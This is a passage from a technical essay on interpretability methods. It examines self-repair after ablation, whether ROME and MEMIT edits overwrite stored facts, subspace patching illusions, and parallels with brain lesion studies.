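Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much of this apparent noise comes from the ablations themselves. They asked Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B whether factual statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried between 52.7% and 56.6% of the verdict.

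They gradually moved the activation of each of these core neurons from its value on a true statement to its value on a matching false one, or the reverse, instead of switching the neurons off. They call the position on this scale the dose, $\lambda$, which is 1 in the clean run, 0 at the midpoint and −1 at the value for the opposite statement.

Their scale shows that zero ablation can mislead. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4 on a true statement and 2 on a false one. The midpoint is 3, so the normal values on the scale are 1 for the true statement and −1 for the false one. Setting the activation to 0 on the true statement gives a dose of −3, well beyond the normal value for a false statement. An experimenter who does this to remove the signal reverses and exaggerates it instead.

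Ahmad and colleagues measured how 81 later units, mostly neurons and parts of attention heads, responded as the dose changed. Between doses of 1 and −1, a straight line described the contribution of a typical unit $r$ well:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $\text{own}_r$ is the unit's contribution at the midpoint and $\gamma_r$ is the strength of its response to the core neurons. The response was reliable in 68 units, and $\gamma_r$ was negative in 52 of them. These 52 units supported the correct verdict more, or opposed it less, as the core signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues selected units whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood, so this proportion is not typical of the models as a whole.

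Straight lines fitted to the responses at three doses predicted the responses at two intermediate doses fairly well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. A backup that switched on only after a large loss would have produced a bend. The evidence covers only one kind of question and one answer position, so it does not refute Rushing and Nanda's finding of noisy repair on ordinary text.

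Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the responses checked, far less than the earlier estimate of 30%. Both estimates can be correct, because removing an output often shortens the residual stream, whereas moving a neuron to its value for the opposite statement need not.

### Which sites end up looking important

Self-repair usually makes a site's ablation effect smaller than its direct effect, so it mainly hides sites that matter. It can also raise a site's rank by reducing the effects of other sites, though it does not make that site's own effect larger.

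In a toy network, the right answer starts with a margin of −6. Site A adds 6 and site B adds 3, so with both intact the margin is 3 and the right answer's probability is 0.953. Site A has a backup that adds 4 when A is removed, but site B has no backup.

| Site ablated | Contribution in the intact network | Added by a backup | Margin after ablation | Fall in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0.222 |
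| B | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.453 |

B contributes half as much as A, but ablating B changes the probability about twice as much. A ranking of sites by ablation effect therefore partly reflects how little backup each site has. This distortion could be systematic, since McGrath and colleagues suggest that more important components are also more likely to be robust to ablation.

Rushing and Nanda are less worried about self-repair in studies that only need to separate important components from unimportant ones. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so partial repair rarely makes them look unimportant. This argument gives less support to claims about storage, which often depend on which site has the *largest* effect.

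Restoring the store in a corrupted run avoids the error in the simplest case. When noise removes the subject, neither the store nor its inactive backup has anything to look up, so restoring the store brings back its full contribution of 6. But if a later head suppresses the answer whenever the store is active, restoring the store also restores the suppression.

### Learned function or by-product

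Self-repair is puzzling because nobody ablates a model's components in ordinary use. A model can learn it without dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. Chinchilla 7B repairs itself even though its developers trained it without dropout. Dropout, which Wang and colleagues suggested as the cause, may still strengthen repair in other models.

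McGrath and colleagues offer another conjecture, without direct evidence, that training updates occasionally break a component and so favor networks that can cope with the loss. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, a 2025 study of fine-tuning, hints that training can affect self-repair. As a model was trained further on the name task, the self-repair of one name mover, head 9.9, increased steadily until an abrupt change. However, the study measured the absolute amount of repair, which can rise simply because the head contributes more and there is more to replace.

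There is better evidence that at least some repair is a by-product. LayerNorm rescales the residual stream regardless of why it shrank. McDougall and colleagues found that copy suppression improves predictions on ordinary text, which is enough to explain why a model would learn it. Rushing and Nanda also propose that many layers reduce whatever error remains in the prediction built up by earlier layers. If one head failed to copy a name, a later head would then copy it.

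In support of this idea, the backup heads sometimes copy names on ordinary text, with no ablation, and they also start copying when they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. But heads for some basic tasks, such as attending to the previous token, do not seem to have backups, so this account probably covers only part of what models do.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that repair always happens because components that opposed the answer in the intact network stop opposing it. They found that seven of the ten later heads they could test in the name task followed their straight-line rule, all with negative slopes. But a backup that contributed nothing in the intact network, and then contributed in proportion to the loss, would produce the same kind of line. In Gong and colleagues' measurements, the eight backups together were already helping the answer before the ablation,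 so not all repair can come from components that stop opposing it.

### What the remedies recover and assume

The simplest remedy is to measure the direct effect instead of the ablation effect. One way is to multiply a component's output by the model's output matrix, with the normalization factor held fixed. Wang and colleagues used path patching, which changes a head's output only along chosen routes to the final scores and leaves the other attention heads unchanged. Both methods rest on the assumption that a site matters only for what it writes towards the answer. They miss stored information that must first pass through later attention, and they overstate the importance of a site whose contribution later layers routinely suppress.

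Freezing later components at their clean outputs has a similar drawback. In the toy network with a store and a relay, ablating the store while the relay is frozen has no effect, because the relay still supplies the 6 units it received in the clean run. Freezing everything downstream to prevent repair would therefore make the store look useless. The experimenter needs to freeze the backup but not the relay, which requires knowing which component is the backup and which is the relay.

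Rushing and Nanda recommend the more limited precautions of avoiding zero ablation, which can change the length of the residual stream the most, and freezing the LayerNorm factor. These remove only the repair that comes from LayerNorm rescaling. When Gong and colleagues froze the factor in the name task, about 80% of the growth in the backups' ablation effects remained, so most of it was not due to rescaling.

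To find backups, Gong and colleagues ablate each candidate twice, once in the intact network and once after removing a chosen set of primary components. They rank the candidates by how much the effect of ablation grows after the removal. In the name task, a randomly chosen documented backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, documented backups ranked higher only 40% of the time on average, so the method was not just detecting a general reaction to damage.

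This method works only if the experimenter already knows which primary components to remove. It was also less accurate outside the well-studied name-mover case. Across twelve tests covering four groups of heads, the rank correlation between a component's score and the repair it performed averaged 0.12. An experimenter could therefore freeze the highest-scoring candidates and still leave much of the repair in place.

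## Edits that outweigh a stored fact without replacing it

The argument that the middle MLP layers store facts relies heavily on ROME's edits. It therefore also relies on premise 4, which says that if changing a site changes the answer, then what the site stored has changed. This premise fails when an edit is an *override*, meaning that it outweighs a stored fact at the output but leaves the fact in the weights.

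In the toy network, the store adds 6 to a starting margin of −3. Suppose an editor leaves the store unchanged and makes another site add 12 to the rival answer whenever the prompt names the subject. The margin becomes −3 + 6 − 12 = −9. The editor could get the same margin by rewriting the store to add −6. Either way, the network gives the rival answer with probability 0.9999. The two edits give different results only when the experimenter sets the edited site's output to zero.

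| Edit | Margin | Probability of the right answer | Margin with the edited site at zero | Probability with the edited site at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store rewritten to add −6 | −9 | 0.0001 | −3 | 0.047 |
| Store intact, another site adds 12 to the rival | −9 | 0.0001 | 3 | 0.953 |

### How ROME computes an edit

ROME changes one MLP's second weight matrix, $W$, which turns the MLP's hidden vector into its output. It first computes a key, $k_*$, to represent the subject by running the model on several texts containing the subject's name and averaging the MLP's hidden vectors at the name's last token.

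The editor then uses gradient descent, with all weights frozen, to search for a value vector, $v_*$, that would make the network predict the new object if the MLP output it at the subject's last token. Extra terms in the loss penalise other changes in the network's behaviour.

Finally, the editor changes the matrix so that it maps the key to the value. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, write the update as

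$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

Here $C$ describes how hidden vectors vary over a sample of text. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. For any other hidden vector $k$, the output shifts by $\Lambda$ times the dot product of $C^{-1}k_*$ and $k$. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that this edit is the rank-one change that maps $k_*$ to $v_*$ while adding the least variance to the MLP's output, assuming that hidden vectors are normally distributed around zero.

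This procedure does not require the layer to have stored the old fact. The formula subtracts $Wk_*$, the layer's existing output for the subject, whatever that output contains. The search for $v_*$ depends on the network's final prediction, which all the other layers also affect. If those layers favour "Seattle", the search can find a vector that favours "Paris" more strongly.

The two-fact matrix from the discussion of distributed encoding shows how this works. Without the Space Needle's location, it stores only that Miles Davis played the trumpet, and it outputs (0, 0) for the Needle's key, (1, 1). Suppose the search returns the value (4, 2). With the two keys as the sample, $C^{-1}k_*$ is (0.5, 0.5) and the denominator is 1, so

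$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}4\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}3&1\\2&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The edited matrix outputs (4, 2) for the Needle and still outputs (2, 2) for Miles Davis, so the edit succeeds completely even though the fact was never stored at that site.

Now suppose the matrix did store the Needle's location, so that it starts with 2 and −2 on the diagonal and outputs (2, −2) for the Needle. If the search returns the same value, the update produces the same edited matrix:

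$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&-2\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}2\\4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}3&1\\2&0\end{pmatrix}$$

In this case, the edit does erase the old entry, so premise 4 is true. But because both starting points lead to the same matrix, the edit's success cannot show which one the editor started from.

### One mask that reverses many edits

If an edit overrides a fact, disabling the edit should restore the old answer. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested this in *One Mask to Rule Them All* with a single mask that sets selected entries of an edited matrix to zero. They trained the mask on 3,000 separate ROME edits to make the old object more probable than the new one. The training also limited how many entries the mask could remove and kept the network's predictions close to those of the unedited model.

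They then applied the mask to 1,700 edits of other facts. For MEMIT, they masked one of the edited layers and used 1,000 edits for training and 1,000 for testing. The table shows how often the mask reversed an unseen edit, making the old object more probable than the new one. Without the mask, the old object was more probable in at most 7.2% of cases.

| Method | Model | Entries zeroed in the masked layer | Unseen edits reversed | Unedited model's top prediction restored |
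|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME | LLaMA-3.2 3B | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME | Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT | LLaMA-3.2 3B | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

The ROME mask also worked on ten relations it was not trained on, reversing 77% of edits in GPT-2 XL and 59% in LLaMA.

#### Whether the reversal is trivial

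One could object that removing an edit is bound to restore the original network. An edit adds one matrix to another, so subtracting the added matrix undoes the edit, even if it had erased the only copy of the fact. The return of the old answer would then not show whether the edited network still stored the fact.

The objection would be decisive if the experimenters had restored the old weights, but the mask sets edited weights to zero. It also can't encode the answers to the test facts, because it wasn't trained on those facts. So the information that brings the old answer back must be in the weights the mask leaves in place.

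In another comparison, Holmov and colleagues selected the largest weights in the edited matrix and either zeroed them or returned them to their values before the edit. Zeroing was far more effective at reversing edits, so its success can't come only from removing the edit's changes to those weights. It may also weaken the layer's output more generally.

These results suggest that old facts survive editing, but not that they are stored outside the edited layer. The mask leaves about 85% to 95% of that layer's matrix in place. If a fact was spread across the whole matrix, the remaining entries could hold enough of it to restore the answer.

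It is also unclear how well the models had learned these facts. In GPT-2 XL, the old objects had an average probability of only 0.045 before editing. A network that had learned nothing about a subject could still give the old object a higher probability than the new one about half the time by chance. Restoring the unedited model's top prediction is a stricter test, but that prediction may not have been the old object.

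#### How attention carries the edit

Holmov and colleagues also measured how much each layer contributed to the new object's score. In GPT-2 XL, the edited MLP contributed 4.55, about 35 times the 0.13 it contributed to the original object's score before the edit. Attention in later layers also contributed much more after the edit. In LLaMA, the edited layer's contribution rose modestly, and attention's contribution rose most at layers 19 to 21. The mask removed most of the extra attention contribution in both models.

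They conclude that edits succeed by "hijacking attention" and not by overwriting knowledge. The claim that edits don't overwrite knowledge needs more support, because attention would also have to carry a properly stored fact from the subject to the end of the prompt. Stronger attention contributions show how the new answer gets there, but they don't show whether the edit overwrote the old fact. The recovery under the mask is better evidence that the old fact remains.

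In a further test, they kept the mask active while making new ROME edits, and the success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They take this to mean that successful edits need the masked weights. But ROME calculates its change by a fixed formula and does not search for another way to change the answer. The result shows that ROME's usual edits depend heavily on those weights, but a method designed to avoid them might still succeed.

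### Old answers that return without a mask

An edited model can also give its old answer when only the prompt changes. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call this *superficial editing*. One of their edited models gave the new answer when asked to name the president of the United States. When they put the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" before the same prompt, it answered Biden, as it had before the edit. They found similar reversals with several editing methods, including ROME and MEMIT. However, they selected test cases in which such reversals occurred, so their rates don't measure how often edited models revert in general.

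They traced the return of the old answer mainly to attention in later layers. Some attention modules raised the old answer's score at the end of the prompt, while the MLPs tended to lower it. In the early layers at the last subject token, the added text weakened the new answer, but it still ranked above the old one.

One would expect this if later attention heads stored part of the old association and the edit did not change them. Geva and colleagues had already found associations of this kind in attention weights. But the added text contained the old answer or described it, so the heads might have copied it from the prompt. A useful control would be to name a person who was neither the old answer nor the new one. If the model gave that person's name as readily, copying would be enough to explain the reversals.

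### Edited facts in two-hop questions

He et al. studied questions that require two facts, such as which country the world's tallest building is in. To answer, a model must identify the Burj Khalifa and then find its location. If an edit makes the Eiffel Tower the tallest building, the answer should change from the United Arab Emirates to France. If an edit instead moves the Burj Khalifa to Spain, the answer should change to Spain.

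Edited models often fail these questions, and there are two obvious explanations. The edit may be so strong that the model gives the edited object even when the correct answer is something else. Or the edit may have missed another copy of the old fact, which the model uses to answer two-hop questions. After the Eiffel Tower edit, the first explanation predicts the answer "Eiffel Tower", and the second predicts "United Arab Emirates".

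When the edit changes the first fact, most of the evidence suggests that it overrides the stored fact without replacing it. In *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024) measured the average probability of each kind of answer before and after ROME edits.

| Model | Answer to the two-hop question | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Edited object, which is wrong | 0.27% | 23.32% |
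| GPT-2 XL | Answer from before the edit | 7.87% | 3.43% |
| GPT-2 XL | Correct answer after the edit | 4.21% | 11.76% |
| GPT-J | Edited object, which is wrong | 0.27% | 41.03% |
| GPT-J | Answer from before the edit | 12.61% | 3.65% |
| GPT-J | Correct answer after the edit | 5.20% | 17.96% |

The old answer's probability fell in both models, and the edited object became the most probable of the three answers. An untouched copy of the old fact would have kept the old answer likely.

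He et al. found that the edited object can also block an answer the model would otherwise get right. After ROME edits to layer 5 of GPT-J, 29.8% of the correct two-hop answers appeared only when they removed the edited object from the output. In the unedited model, the corresponding figure for the intermediate answer was 3.2%. They suggest that ROME adds a stronger competing signal and leaves the original knowledge in place. They also note that the original answer stayed among the ten most probable tokens in 46% of cases. This is weaker evidence, because a well-known city could rank in the top ten for a location question even if the model had no stored fact about the subject.

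An edited model can wrongly give the new object in answer to simpler questions too. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-J about a different property of an edited subject, the edited object's average probability rose from 0.63% to 54.15%. For example, a model edited to make Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft would tend to answer "Steve Jobs" when asked when Microsoft was founded. This fits the idea that the edit overrides stored facts, but the edit may also have erased other information about the subject. ROME's key represents the subject rather than a particular fact about it, so the update replaces the layer's entire output for that key.

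Override explains the failures less well when the edit changes the second fact. A question about the tallest building does not name the Burj Khalifa, so the prompt lacks the name's last token, from which ROME takes its key. After He and colleagues edited layer 5, the model correctly answered 79.7% of direct questions about the edited fact but only 3.9% of two-hop questions. Editing layer 20 instead raised two-hop accuracy to 10.0%, even though accuracy on direct questions fell to 28.1%.

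They attribute this to the order of the two steps. The model has to identify the Burj Khalifa before it can use the building's location, and by then the computation may have passed the edited layer. So they inserted the new fact separately at layers 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20. This raised two-hop accuracy to 39.8% for edits to the second fact, but for edits to the first fact it lowered accuracy to 23.3%, from 28.3% with layer 5 alone.

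The success of these extra copies shows that having the new fact available in later layers helps, but not that the original network kept redundant copies of the old fact there. A single store in a later layer would also escape an edit at layer 5. Distinguishing these possibilities would require knowing how often the network gave the old answer to the failed questions, and which weights supplied that answer.

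The extra copies also strengthened the override. With six edited layers, the edited object blocked 55.8% of otherwise correct answers to questions about an edited first fact. On a separate test of related subjects that shared the original object, the model preferred the true object in 17.0% of cases, compared with 76.3% when only layer 5 was edited.

### Edits at random attention heads

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* shows even more directly that an edit can succeed at an arbitrary site. An earlier method had selected 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 attention heads because classifiers using their activations were best at telling true answers from false ones. In the paper's truthfulness experiments, editing 16 random heads often worked as well as editing the selected ones.

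The experimenters trained edits on pairs of true and false answers to the same questions. At each edited layer, the intervention added

$$(a^{\top}o)\,W b$$

to the residual stream, where $o$ combines the outputs of all the layer's heads and $W$ is the matrix that projects them into the stream. The trained vector $a$ sets the strength of the edit for each input, and $b$ sets its direction. To confine an edit to certain heads, the experimenters allowed only those heads' entries in $b$ to differ from zero.

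The best edits at the 16 selected heads worked about as well as training that could alter the output of every head. This is weaker evidence than it seems that truthfulness was located in those heads, because when the experimenters edited 24 random heads one at a time, 5 of them also matched the training of all heads. Classifiers had not read truthfulness with high accuracy from the activations of any of those 5.

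The score combined truthfulness with informativeness, so a model could not do well by refusing to answer. The selected heads kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, which were scored by comparing the probabilities of fixed answers. They may therefore have some special connection to how the model rates answers, even though they were not needed to control what it wrote.

These edits were only partly restricted to a single head. The restriction applied to $b$, which determines where the edit writes, but not to $a$, which could draw on every head in the layer. The edit may therefore have used a random head only to output information from other heads. This makes the result weaker evidence of what one head can do, but no less of a problem for premise 4.

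### A patch through an unused route

Makelov and colleagues found a similar problem in *subspace patching*, which copies only part of an activation from one run into another. The experimenter chooses a direction in the space of activations, represented by a vector $v$ of length 1, and replaces only the activation's coordinate along that direction. If the original activation is $x$ and the other run's activation is $x'$, the patched activation is

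$$x + (v^{\top}x' - v^{\top}x)\,v$$

Their example is a network that takes a number $n$, computes the hidden vector $(n, 0, n)$, and outputs twice the second component plus the third, which equals $n$. The first component is *disconnected*, because it varies with the input but never affects the output. The second is *dormant*, because it could affect the output but is always 0 on ordinary inputs. Only the third carries the number from input to output.

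Suppose we patch from an input of 5 into a run with an input of 1, along a direction that combines the first two components equally. The hidden vector changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output for an input of 5, even though the patch does not change the third component, which normally carries the input. The difference between the inputs in the disconnected first component determines how strongly the patch activates the dormant second one.

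Makelov and colleagues call it an illusion to conclude from such a patch that the chosen direction normally carries the information. They found an apparent case in GPT-2 small, on the name task from the self-repair experiments. Patching one direction in an MLP's hidden vector reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but by only 13.5% after they removed the disconnected part of that direction. Patching the whole hidden vector slightly increased the preference. They also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

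The same pattern appeared when patching between pairs of facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching along some directions could change the answer from one landmark's city to another's, but removing the disconnected part of those directions or patching the whole MLP activation eliminated the effect.

#### The link to rank-one edits

A patch along one direction and a ROME edit change an MLP's output in similar ways. With $W$ again the MLP's second matrix, they add the following terms:

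$$\text{patch: } (v^{\top}x' - v^{\top}x)\,Wv \qquad\qquad \text{edit: } (b^{\top}x)\,\Lambda$$

Here $b$ is $C^{-1}k_*$ from the ROME formula. Both interventions compute a single number from the hidden vector and use it to scale a fixed change in the output. An edit can therefore detect the subject from parts of the hidden vector that did not affect the original matrix's output, and connect those parts to a new answer.

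Makelov and colleagues approximated ROME edits with a looser kind of subspace intervention, in which the direction $v$ need not have length 1 and the coordinate from the other run is zero. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, the two interventions were very similar on every measure they used. When they removed the disconnected part of $v$, the rewrite scores fell below 0.001. They also proved that for every one-direction patch of this kind, there is a rank-one edit that makes the same change at the patched token.

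Edits that outweigh a stored fact without replacing it may explain Hase and colleagues' finding that ROME works at layers with little tracing effect. Makelov and colleagues expect directions suitable for such edits to exist in almost any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream. They do not consider the edits illusory, since an edit is supposed to change the network, but an edit's success does not show that the layer had stored the fact.

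#### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject this description in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later computations ignore, so a useful direction may well have a disconnected part. Removing that part can weaken a good explanation.

Wu and colleagues apply the test to the third component of the small network, which Makelov and colleagues treat as the real carrier. Part of this direction is also disconnected from the output, because a change in the third component can cancel a change in the second. Wu and colleagues remove that part and patch along the remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from input 5 into input 1 then gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the real carrier seems to fail the test.

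This calculation depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define a patch using a direction of length 1, and rescaling the remainder to that length makes the output 5 again. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger, but in this network it removes the discrepancy. However, the direction that Makelov and colleagues call illusory also passes the rescaled test, because the output depends on only one direction in the hidden space and both remainders point along it. This network therefore cannot show whether the test separates real carriers from illusory ones.

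Wu and colleagues' objections to the language-model experiments are stronger. In the name task, the patch changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components share this task, so one component that moves the preference almost halfway is still important. In the factual experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only return the second fact's answer, and that a proper test would train on many facts and evaluate on others.

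That criticism weakens the factual experiment as evidence about subspace patching in general, but it also applies to using ROME to locate facts, because ROME too optimizes a vector to produce one chosen answer for one subject. Success on that subject can't show that the edited layer has a general role in storing facts.

The two groups also disagree about what counts as the true explanation of a network. Makelov and colleagues admit that they have no general definition, and that rotating the coordinates of their small network can make the illusory direction look like the real one. They prefer to treat heads and MLP layers as separate units because these often do different kinds of work. Their argument against inferring storage from editing does not depend on settling this dispute, because the ROME formula can write an answer into a layer that never held the fact.

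### States that the network does not normally produce

Many of these interventions succeed by putting the network into a state that no ordinary input would produce. In Makelov and colleagues' name task, later heads use a particular direction to choose between the names. The MLP's output along that direction normally varied only weakly with the order of the names, but after the patch it varied strongly and with the opposite sign. The effect shows what later layers can do with such an output, but not what the MLP ordinarily contributes.

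Weight edits can create unusual states on every later run. Signs of this include the 35-fold increase that Holmov and colleagues measured in GPT-2 XL and worse prediction of ordinary text. ROME edits raised the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 17.8 to 44.5 on average, and one edit raised it to more than 21 million. Applying the mask to that edit lowered perplexity to 55.0. He and colleagues found that their six-layer edits also made GPT-J's writing much more repetitive.

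However, an edit that leaves ordinary behaviour almost unchanged may still be an override. MEMIT raised GPT-2 XL's average perplexity only from 17.8 to 17.9, yet Holmov and colleagues' mask reversed 74% of unseen MEMIT edits.

An intervention that produces an unusual state is not always misleading. In Makelov and colleagues' small network, ordinary inputs always give the first and third components the same value. Patching only the third component from an input of 5 into a run with an input of 1 produces (1, 0, 5), which no input can produce. Yet this patch correctly identifies the component that carries the number, because the mismatch with the first component does not affect the output. The misleading patch produces (3, 2, 1), and its entire effect comes from the unusual value of the second component.

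## The same inference in lesion studies of the brain

Neurologists inferred what brain regions do from the effects of lesions long before anyone could ablate part of a language model. A lesion is damage to part of a brain, or the silencing of that part. If a lesion in region X impairs ability Y, they infer that X does Y. In the nineteenth century, Paul Broca linked a patient's loss of speech to damage in the left hemisphere. In the twentieth, surgeons removed part of Henry Molaison's temporal lobes, mainly the hippocampus, and he then had severe difficulty forming new memories. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* recounts how researchers inferred from his case that the hippocampus plays a crucial role in acquiring new memories. That conclusion is about learning, and it does not show where the brain stores a memory after it has formed.

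The four premises behind storage claims about networks have close counterparts here:

1. The deficit shows what the region does in an intact brain.
2. The region supplies the lost ability or memory, and does not merely connect or support the parts that do.
3. The ability or memory depends on one place, so the size of a deficit shows how much a region contributes.
4. If the behaviour is gone, whatever the brain had stored is gone too.

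Neuroscientists have found exceptions to all four.

### Lesions in a processor with known workings

The psychologist Richard Gregory used the example of a radio to show why a deficit is a poor guide to function. Removing a resistor may make the radio howl, but the rest of the circuit produces the howl, and the resistor's function is not to prevent it.

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested the lesion method on a more complicated device. They were inspired by the biologist Yuri Lazebnik, who had imagined colleagues studying radios by shooting metal particles at them and noting which damage went with which fault. Jonas and Kording used the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an early Atari games console. Engineers had reconstructed its complete wiring, so a simulation could reproduce the state of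 each of the processor's 3,510 transistors.

Jonas and Kording removed one transistor at a time and checked whether the processor could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of 1,560 others kept all three games from starting. Removing any of the remaining 385 kept only one or two of the games from starting.

Jonas and Kording consider it grossly misleading to call a transistor that only Donkey Kong needs a Donkey Kong transistor, because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as addition, that aren't specific to any game. If only one game uses a certain operation while starting up, a lesion to that operation will look specific to that game. It would be even less accurate to say that the transistor stores Donkey Kong, because none of the processor's 3,510 transistors holds the game. The processor reads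 each game's instructions from a separate memory.

These lesions could not have been more precise, but Jonas and Kording suggest that a simpler task would have helped, such as making the processor repeat one arithmetic operation. They also accept that removing something larger, such as the whole graphics chip, might reveal roughly what it does, though they would not call that understanding. Their experiment shows how badly lesion studies can go wrong when the behaviour is much more complex than the part removed, but it does not prove that lesions can never localize a function.

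### What single and double dissociations establish

Researchers try to make lesion evidence more specific by comparing tasks. In a *single dissociation*, damage to a region impairs task A but not task B. This suggests the two tasks are at least partly independent, but A may simply be harder. Suppose both tasks draw on one general resource, and before the damage a patient has an answer margin of 1 on A and 5 on B. If the damage lowers both margins by 2, they become −1 and 3, so the patient fails A and passes B even though both tasks were affected equally.

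In a *double dissociation*, damage to region a impairs only task A, and damage to region b impairs only task B. A difference in difficulty cannot explain this pattern, because task A cannot be both harder and easier than task B. The two tasks must depend on the two regions to different degrees.

This does not show that each region is devoted to one task. Suppose both tasks start from a margin of −3. Region a adds 4 to the margin on task A and 2 on task B, while region b adds 2 on task A and 4 on task B.

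| Lesion | Margin on task A | Margin on task B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 |
| Region a | −1 | 1 |
| Region b | 1 | −1 |

If a patient passes a task whenever the margin is above zero, the lesions produce a perfect double dissociation even though both regions contribute to both tasks. This is because losing the smaller contribution to a task still leaves the margin above zero.

In 1995, David Plaut described a double dissociation in a simulated reading network. Damage in one place impaired the reading of abstract words more than concrete ones, and damage elsewhere impaired concrete words more, although the network had no separate components for the two kinds of word. A single store that reaches two tasks through different relays would also produce a double dissociation, and could have done so in Elhelo and colleagues' experiments on question formats.

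Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues (2016), in *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping*, draw on Young, Hilgetag and Scannell's (2000) critique of dissociations. They argue that adding a third region and a third task does not solve the problem with dissociations, because regions interact. Strictly, inferring what each region contributes would require testing every combination of intact and damaged regions.

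### Effects at a distance

Damage in one place can disturb the activity of a distant, undamaged region, which neurologists call *diaschisis*. The deficit may then come from the distant region rather than the damaged one. Seghier and Price (2023), in *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses*, therefore distinguish intact tissue from tissue that looks healthy on a scan but works abnormally. Alstott, Breakspear and colleagues (2009), in *Modeling the Impact of Lesions in the Human Brain*, write that the disturbances lesions cause depend sensitively, and often unpredictably, on the lesion site.

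In the *Sprague effect*, damage to the visual cortex on one side of the brain impairs vision, and a second lesion, to the superior colliculus on the opposite side, partly restores it. The superior colliculus is a midbrain structure that helps direct the gaze. The second lesion could not have restored any of the lost ability if the first had destroyed everything needed for it. Some circuit that could support the ability must therefore have survived the first lesion, but something prevented it from controlling behaviour.

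A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose that a surviving visual circuit adds 6 to a starting margin of −3, the colliculus subtracts 5, and the visual cortex adds 5 to cancel the colliculus:

$$m = -3 + 6 - 5 + 5 = 3$$

Damaging the cortex lowers the margin to −2, and the animal fails. Damaging the colliculus as well returns the margin to 3. The cortex has a large effect even though it supplies none of the visual information that the surviving circuit uses. This is one arrangement that would produce the Sprague effect, not an established account of the circuit.

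Patient studies are poor evidence that a lesion can improve performance. Moore, Demeyere and colleagues (2023), in *Lesion mapping in neuropsychological research*, give the example of a study of language in which every patient has a lesion. Patients with damage to the right hemisphere will tend to do better than the rest, because their lesions are less likely to affect the language areas on the left. The analysis would then link right-sided damage to better language, even though the damage improved nothing. To show an improvement, experimenters need to test the same animal before and after the second lesion.

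#### Brief silencing and permanent loss

Experimenters can also silence a region for minutes or even milliseconds, which gives the brain little time to reorganize, but the resulting deficit can still mislead. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* describes cases in which silencing a sensory or motor area of the forebrain causes a profound deficit, while animals that have permanently lost the area are unaffected or recover within days. If the area were the only source of the behaviour, its permanent loss should do at least as much harm.

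A 2015 study of songbirds by Otchy and colleagues suggests an explanation. Silencing one forebrain region disrupted the birds' behaviour through its effect on a second region downstream. The behaviour recovered once the downstream region had adjusted its activity. The first region's input seems to have kept the downstream region working without determining what it did. Neuroscientists call this role *permissive* rather than *instructive*. Zero ablation carries a similar risk in a language model because it removes both the information in an activation and the typical level of activity that later layers receive.

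Recovery alone does not show that a region's role was permissive, because another region may have taken over its function. Brief and permanent lesions of the same region can also have opposite effects, so a result from one method may not hold for the other. *Methods matter* (Bell and Bultitude, 2018) cites studies of the frontal eye fields, which help control eye movements. Permanent damage impaired people's ability to hold back an eye movement, whereas briefly disrupting the area with magnetic pulses improved it.

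### Lashley's search for the memory trace

Karl Lashley, an American psychologist, spent much of his career trying to find the *engram*, the lasting physical trace of a memory. He removed parts of rats' cortex and counted their errors in mazes. W. W. Norton's *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate* describes results for three levels of maze difficulty and six degrees of damage. Larger lesions caused more errors, especially in difficult mazes, but the location of the damage made little difference.

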